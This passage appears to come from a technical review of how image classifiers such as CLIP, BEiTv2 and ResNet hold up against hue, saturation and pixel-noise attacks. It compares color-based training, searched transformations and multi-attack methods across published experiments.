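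The CLIP and BEiTv2 models also classified images in different ways. BEiTv2 had been trained directly on the ImageNet classes. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and Zimmerli and colleagues had it choose the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a red fox". A fox shifted to blue no longer fits that phrase very well. Several ImageNet class names include a color, and captions often mention colors, so color probably affects CLIP's matches. Some of its hue errors may come from this way of classifying rather than from the pretraining.

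The published models differ in other ways too, possibly including whether they were trained with random color augmentation. If a model was trained this way, a low attack success rate against it would not be evidence that scale protects against color shifts. Isolating the effect of scale would require training several sizes of one design with the same augmentation.

### A random hue is not the worst hue

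All these rates come from a single random draw per picture, so they are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. The hue test resembles the first trial of the 2018 attack, whose success rate against VGG16 rose from 14% on that trial to about 94% over the full search. With more tries, the 7.7% for BEiTv2 could stay the same or rise to nearly 100%, depending on whether the same pictures fail under every hue.

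The saturation results are more informative because they put an upper bound on the models' error rates on nearly gray pictures. One draw in nine leaves a picture with less than 30% of its original saturation. Even if all the second BEiTv2 model's saturation errors fell among these pictures, it would have misclassified only about 10% of them. For the weakest CLIP model in the table, the same calculation gives 37%, which is too loose a bound to be reassuring.

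A sweep of the color wheel in one-degree steps would take 360 times as many runs as the random test, which is still feasible. It would show whether the ranking of the models changes when the attacker can choose the hue. Adding one ℓ∞-trained network to the sweep would allow both kinds of protection to be compared on the same scale.

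## What color training does for other kinds of robustness

Training a network on hue and saturation shifts makes it better at handling those shifts, as Hosseini and Poovendran showed with a VGG16 trained on random ones. It is much less clear whether this training also helps with fog, pixel noise or a new color on a single object. None of the experiments described here trained a network on worst-case hue and saturation shifts alone and then tested it on other changes, so the evidence comes from theory and from partly similar experiments.

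### Two directions out of 3,072

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Uniform color shifts move that point along a surface with only two dimensions, one for hue and one for saturation. A network can give the same answer everywhere on this surface and still change its answer when the picture moves in any of the other 3,070 directions. Pixel noise lies almost entirely in those other directions, which is the main reason to expect little from color training. (Fog is a less clear case, because it washes out colors as well as hiding detail.)

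This count understates how broad color training is. A hue shift changes each pixel according to that pixel's color, so the two directions differ from picture to picture. The 50,000 training pictures together cover far more than two directions.

Still, uniform hue and saturation shifts are a small set of changes, and training on a small set tends to give narrow protection. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) observe in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that networks robust to one restrictive set of changes remain fragile to others, and that even robustness to several such sets leaves gaps. Their perceptual training, which allows any change that looks small enough, gave more than twice the accuracy of the next best model against a combination of five attacks not used in training. But hue attacks on perceptually trained networks showed that this protection did not extend to large hue shifts.

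### What the network uses instead of color

The argument for broad gains is that a network without color has to rely more on shape. In the extreme case, a network receives only the value channel. Uniform hue and saturation shifts leave value unchanged, so they can't change this network's predictions.

Perfect robustness to hue and saturation shifts does not guarantee any robustness to pixel noise. A network that sees only each pixel's value, the largest of its three color components, is unaffected by hue and saturation shifts, but pixel noise can still fool it. An ℓ∞ attacker who raises or lowers all three components of a pixel by ε changes its value by the same amount. The attacker can therefore add the full amount of noise to the network's input, and ordinary training on value alone would give the network no special protection.

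ColorFool could fool the network too, because it holds the lightness channel of Lab fixed instead of value. A medium gray wall, with all three components at 0.5, has a lightness of about 53, and so does pure red. Turning the wall red therefore barely changes its lightness but doubles its value from 0.5 to 1.

Any carry-over from color training must then depend on which features the network learns, and a simple example shows that the result can go either way. Take a classifier with two inputs, a shape feature and a color feature. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and chooses the correct class if the sum is positive. An ℓ∞ attacker may change both features by up to ε. The smallest ε that brings the sum down to zero is the margin:

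margin = (w₁ · shape + w₂ · color) / (|w₁| + |w₂|)

With equal weights, w = (1, 1), the margin is the average of the two features. If color training sets the color weight to zero, giving w = (1, 0), the margin is the shape feature alone.

| Picture (shape, color) | Margin with w = (1, 1) | Margin with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | Wrong answer | 1 |

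Removing color makes the classifier easier to fool on the first picture, where color is stronger evidence than shape, and harder to fool on the second, where it is weaker. In general, removing color helps whenever the color feature is smaller than the shape feature. In the third picture, color suggests the wrong class, as it might in photographs from a new source, and the classifier is right only when color is removed.

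A real network is more complicated, because training on color shifts also changes how it measures shape. But the example suggests that the effect on robustness to pixel noise could depend on how informative a dataset's colors are.

### A theorem about the cost of ignoring color

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, a paper on defending one network against several kinds of attack, argue that ignoring color has a cost. For small pixel changes of size ε, they write the worst-case loss as

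worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + ε · ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and ‖g‖ is its size, averaged over pictures. A network with a smaller gradient is less sensitive to small changes. The gradient can't shrink to nothing, though, because the network has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. The theorem expresses this by requiring g to reach at least some amount C along a useful direction u.

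Without further conditions, the smallest gradient g that meets this requirement has size C/‖u‖. If the network must also ignore small color changes, g must be perpendicular to all the color directions at that picture. Its size is then at least C/d, where d is the distance from u to the nearest combination of color directions. If u points partly along those directions, d is smaller than ‖u‖, so the gradient has to be larger and the network more sensitive to pixel noise.

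How much larger depends on the angle between u and the color directions. With ordinary (ℓ2) distances, the smallest gradient grows by a factor of 1/sin(angle):

- At 30°, it doubles.
- At 60°, it grows by 15%.
- If u were a random direction in 3,072 dimensions and there were two color directions, it would typically grow by about 0.03%.

The theorem therefore gives the sign of the effect but not its size, which could be negligible. It covers only very small color changes, so it provides little information about a hue shift of half a turn. The proof applies to ℓ2 but not to ℓ∞. Most importantly, the theorem compares the smallest possible gradients, and a trained network's gradient may be larger. In the linear example, equal weights were a poor choice for the picture (1, 0.5), which is why removing color could increase its margin.

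### Digits on colored backgrounds

The shape argument does hold in an experiment designed so that color misleads the network. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) put handwritten digits from the MNIST collection on colored backgrounds. In one training set, the digits 0 to 4 had blue backgrounds and the digits 5 to 9 had red ones. When every test digit had a red background, the ordinarily trained network was right only about half the time and misclassified nearly all the digits from 0 to 4. In a harsher version, only the zeros had red backgrounds in training, and accuracy on test digits with red backgrounds fell to around 10%, no better than guessing.

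Robey then trained networks on digits whose backgrounds he had varied with an image-to-image network. These networks reached close to 98% in the first experiment and well over 95% in the second. They could no longer use the background color, so they learned the shapes. With pure colors, changing the background from blue to red is exactly a 120° hue shift of the whole image, because the white digits have no saturation and stay white. Training on uniform hue shifts should therefore have worked as well.

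But the tests used the same change of background as the training, so they don't show that the robustness carries over to other kinds of change. The link between color and class was also artificially strong. Color seems to matter less on SVHN's house numbers, where Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack rarely fooled even an ordinary network. Training on recolored versions of gray house numbers raised accuracy on color ones by about 3%, and training on gray versions of color ones didn't improve accuracy. Robey attributes both weak results to the fact that many SVHN pictures are already nearly gray.

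There is better evidence that robustness to mild loss of color carries over to severe loss. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), an earlier paper that became a chapter of the thesis, used pictures of street signs with five levels of damage. A network learned from unlabeled pictures to imitate level 2 damage. The classifier trained on undamaged signs and these imitations, and was then tested on levels 3 to 5.

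| Accuracy on signs that have lost color | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| Pixel-norm adversarial training | 84.7% | 75.2% | 64.9% |
| Training on imitated color loss | 90.5% | 89.6% | 89.4% |

The classifier trained on imitated color loss hardly got worse as the damage increased, even though the other two had trained on real, labeled pictures from level 2. The pixel-norm network's low scores are consistent with its greater weakness to color attacks in other experiments. However, robustness to a stronger version of the same change is the easiest kind of transfer to get. The street-sign tests used separate training for snow, haze and rain and varied one kind of damage at a time, so they don't show whether training on color loss also helps with haze.

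### Gradient search against random draws

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* describes three ways to choose the altered training pictures. The first uses gradient steps to find a damaging setting of the change. The second draws k random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss. The third draws k random settings and trains on all of them. Comparing the three helps show whether searching for the worst case is worth the computation.

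In Robey's experiments, gradient search did worse than the two methods that use random draws. When backgrounds changed from blue to red, it reached about 90% accuracy, while the other two exceeded 95%. When Robey trained on dark SVHN pictures and tested on bright ones, ordinary training reached about 30%, both random-draw methods exceeded 60%, and gradient search did very poorly. When the training pictures had medium brightness and the test included every level, gradient search scored about 10 points below ordinary training.

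Robey suggests that gradient steps cannot make good use of the geometry of the learned image generator. These steps may also push the generator toward settings that produce unnatural-looking pictures. The HSV formula can't fail that way, so these results are weak evidence against gradient search for hue and saturation.

The two methods with random draws performed about equally, but this is only weak evidence that keeping the worst draw adds nothing, because the published procedure barely selects for difficulty. It draws a setting for every picture in a batch, adds up the losses, and keeps the whole set if the total is the highest so far. In a large batch, hard and easy draws mostly cancel out. If the losses are roughly normal and independent, the worst of ten draws for a single picture has a loss about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For a batch of 64 pictures, choosing by the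 total raises the average loss by only about 0.19 standard deviations. Choosing the worst draw separately for each picture would be a much stronger test of whether keeping the worst draw helps.

### Searched transformations and pictures from new sources

The best evidence that a search can bring broader gains comes from Volpi and Murino's *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019). They combined simple photo-software edits, none of which rotates the hue. Some change color by strengthening or weakening all colors by up to 40%, or by adding a constant to the red, green or blue channel. Others change brightness, contrast or sharpness.

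Each transformation is a sequence of three edits for digits and five for CIFAR-10. With 211 possible edits, there are about 9.4 million sequences of three. The search finds the one sequence that does the most damage to a whole set of pictures, whereas the 2018 attack finds a separate shift for each picture.

Volpi and Murino compared random augmentation, which draws a new sequence for each training picture, with the following procedure:

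1. Start with a list that contains only "no change".
2. Train for a while, changing each picture by a sequence drawn at random from the list.
3. Search for the sequence that lowers the network's accuracy most, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has about 100 sequences, then finish the training.

For step 3, they tried a random search, which keeps the most damaging of 100 sequences, and an evolutionary search, which recombines and mutates the most damaging sequences over ten generations.

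The ordinary network classified 99.3% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly and resisted many of the random sequences, but its accuracy fell to 12.2% under the worst sequence that the evolutionary search found. Random augmentation raised this to 92.7%, and the two versions that used search reached about 98%.

The more interesting tests ran the models, without further training, on pictures from other sources. SYN contains computer-generated digits, MNIST-M has MNIST digits blended with color photographs, and USPS has digits from postal mail. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set made to resemble CIFAR-10, and STL is a separate collection with mostly the same classes.

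| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary | Random augmentation | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 36.5% | 39.5% | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| MNIST → SYN | 47.7% | 60.3% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.0% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 81.2% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 87.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 46.6% | 50.3% | 52.6% | 53.4% |

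Training with the evolutionary search did better than ordinary training on all six. Random augmentation provided almost nine tenths of that gain on SYN, just over half on STL, and only about a quarter on SVHN. The gap of more than nine points on SVHN is too large to be due to chance, although results there varied by about five points between runs.

All the networks in the digit comparison trained for a million steps, but training length differed in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The networks with ordinary training and random augmentation trained for 200 passes through the data. The searched networks trained for five passes after each of 100 searches, or 500 passes in total, and then continued. Some of the searched networks' advantage on STL may come from this longer training.

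These results also can't show what the color edits contributed. Volpi and Murino point out that accuracy improved even on USPS, whose digits differ from MNIST's only in shape, although most of their edits affect color. This may reflect carry-over from color to shape, but the gain was less than three points, and the edits to contrast and sharpness could easily explain it. Repeating the experiment with only the color edits would help.

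In a separate experiment on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, the search beat random augmentation by only about one point under the worst transformations (82% against 81%). The advantage of searching therefore depends on the task, even when the edits are similar.

Volpi and Murino also ran the 2018 attack on the digit networks, which tests the reverse: whether training on other edits protects against hue and saturation shifts. Accuracy under attack was 97.9% for the ordinary network, 98.5% with random augmentation, and 97.4% and 97.1% for the searched versions. These differences are small and mostly within the variation between runs. Training had little room to improve accuracy because the digits are white on black and the attack can only tint them.

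### Colored masks

Zimmerli and colleagues found a limit on what a network learns from color training. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 with semi-transparent geometric masks laid over half of the images. They trained one version on a single mask pattern in one color scheme, another on that pattern in two color schemes, and a third on random patterns in the same two schemes. The tests included new patterns and a new color scheme.

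The added robustness carried over to new patterns but not to new colors. In a test on ten easily distinguished classes, the version trained on one pattern and one color scheme was much more robust than other models to a different pattern in the same colors. With no time limit, six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the most opaque masks, so the masks did not hide the objects.

The networks seem to have learned to ignore particular colors rather than color in general. A network trained only on small hue shifts might therefore fail on larger ones, which is a reason to train on the whole color wheel, or as much of it as the labels allow. Training on the full wheel would not necessarily fail in the same way, because no new hues would be left to test. But uniform shifts never produce new combinations of hues, such as a green dog in front of an unchanged lawn, so those would still be untested.

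A mask also differs from a color shift because it adds edges and hides parts of the object. Training each network on uniform shifts from half of the color wheel and testing it on the other half would be a closer analogy.

### Color attacks and pixel noise in one training run

In most experiments that train on color attacks and pixel noise together, gains in robustness to one come with losses in robustness to the other. GAT's semantic changes, for example, came with lower accuracy under ℓ∞ noise. Xie and colleagues studied this conflict with seven attacks: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, the 2018 attack (called HSVAdv there), and four other color attacks. The table compares four methods that each trained ResNet-34 networks on all seven attacks, using CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

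| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses (Mean-AT) | 73.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| Added learned noise (MNG) | 71.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Balancing of several pixel norms (RAMP) | 51.3% | 25.5% | 3.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.4% |

A network trained on ℓ∞ noise alone reached about the same ℓ∞ accuracy as RAMP, so averaging in the other six attacks lowered that accuracy by around 18 points. Xie and colleagues see this drop as the conflict that their theorem predicts. A simpler possible explanation is that the ℓ∞-noise version of each training picture counted for only a seventh of the averaged loss. Training with a larger weight on ℓ∞ noise would show how much of the drop comes from the low weight.

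TaFD is designed to avoid this conflict. A small network predicts which group of attacks a picture belongs to, and some layers of the classifier then use separate weights for that group. Without this sorting, accuracy fell from 13.6% to 10.0% under ℓ∞ noise and from 33.4% to 25.7% under the 2018 attack. Sharing all the weights therefore seems to hurt both kinds of robustness, although the full version also has more weights.

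The balance also depends on the network's design. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 trained by averaging the losses scored 26.0% under ℓ∞ noise and 59.2% under the 2018 attack. With the same method, MobileViT, a small network that is partly a transformer, scored 38.9% and 30.5%. TaFD raised MobileViT's scores to 40.8% and 47.5%, so even if the two kinds of robustness conflict, improving one does not always reduce the other.

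The figures for the 2018 attack may be too high because Xie and colleagues tested the color attacks with the same ten-step setting they used in training, while the original search makes up to 1,000 tries. They also don't report a network trained on the 2018 attack alone, so their results don't show how that training affects ℓ∞ accuracy.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to isolating color. They trained networks on one type of attack and tested them on others. Their color attack, ReColorAdv, recolors the whole picture with one function, so pixels of the same color change alike, but different colors can shift in different directions. Robustness carried over more between ReColorAdv and ℓ∞ noise than between either one and spatial attacks, which move pixels instead of recoloring them.

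This is the most direct evidence that color training can help against pixel noise, but it may not extend to hue and saturation shifts. Laidlaw and Feizi restricted the function so that people could not tell the new picture from the original. Such small color changes can meet or nearly meet an ℓ∞ bound, so the two training sets probably overlap. A half turn of hue far exceeds any such bound except on nearly gray pictures, and a network trained on half turns is trained on few small changes.
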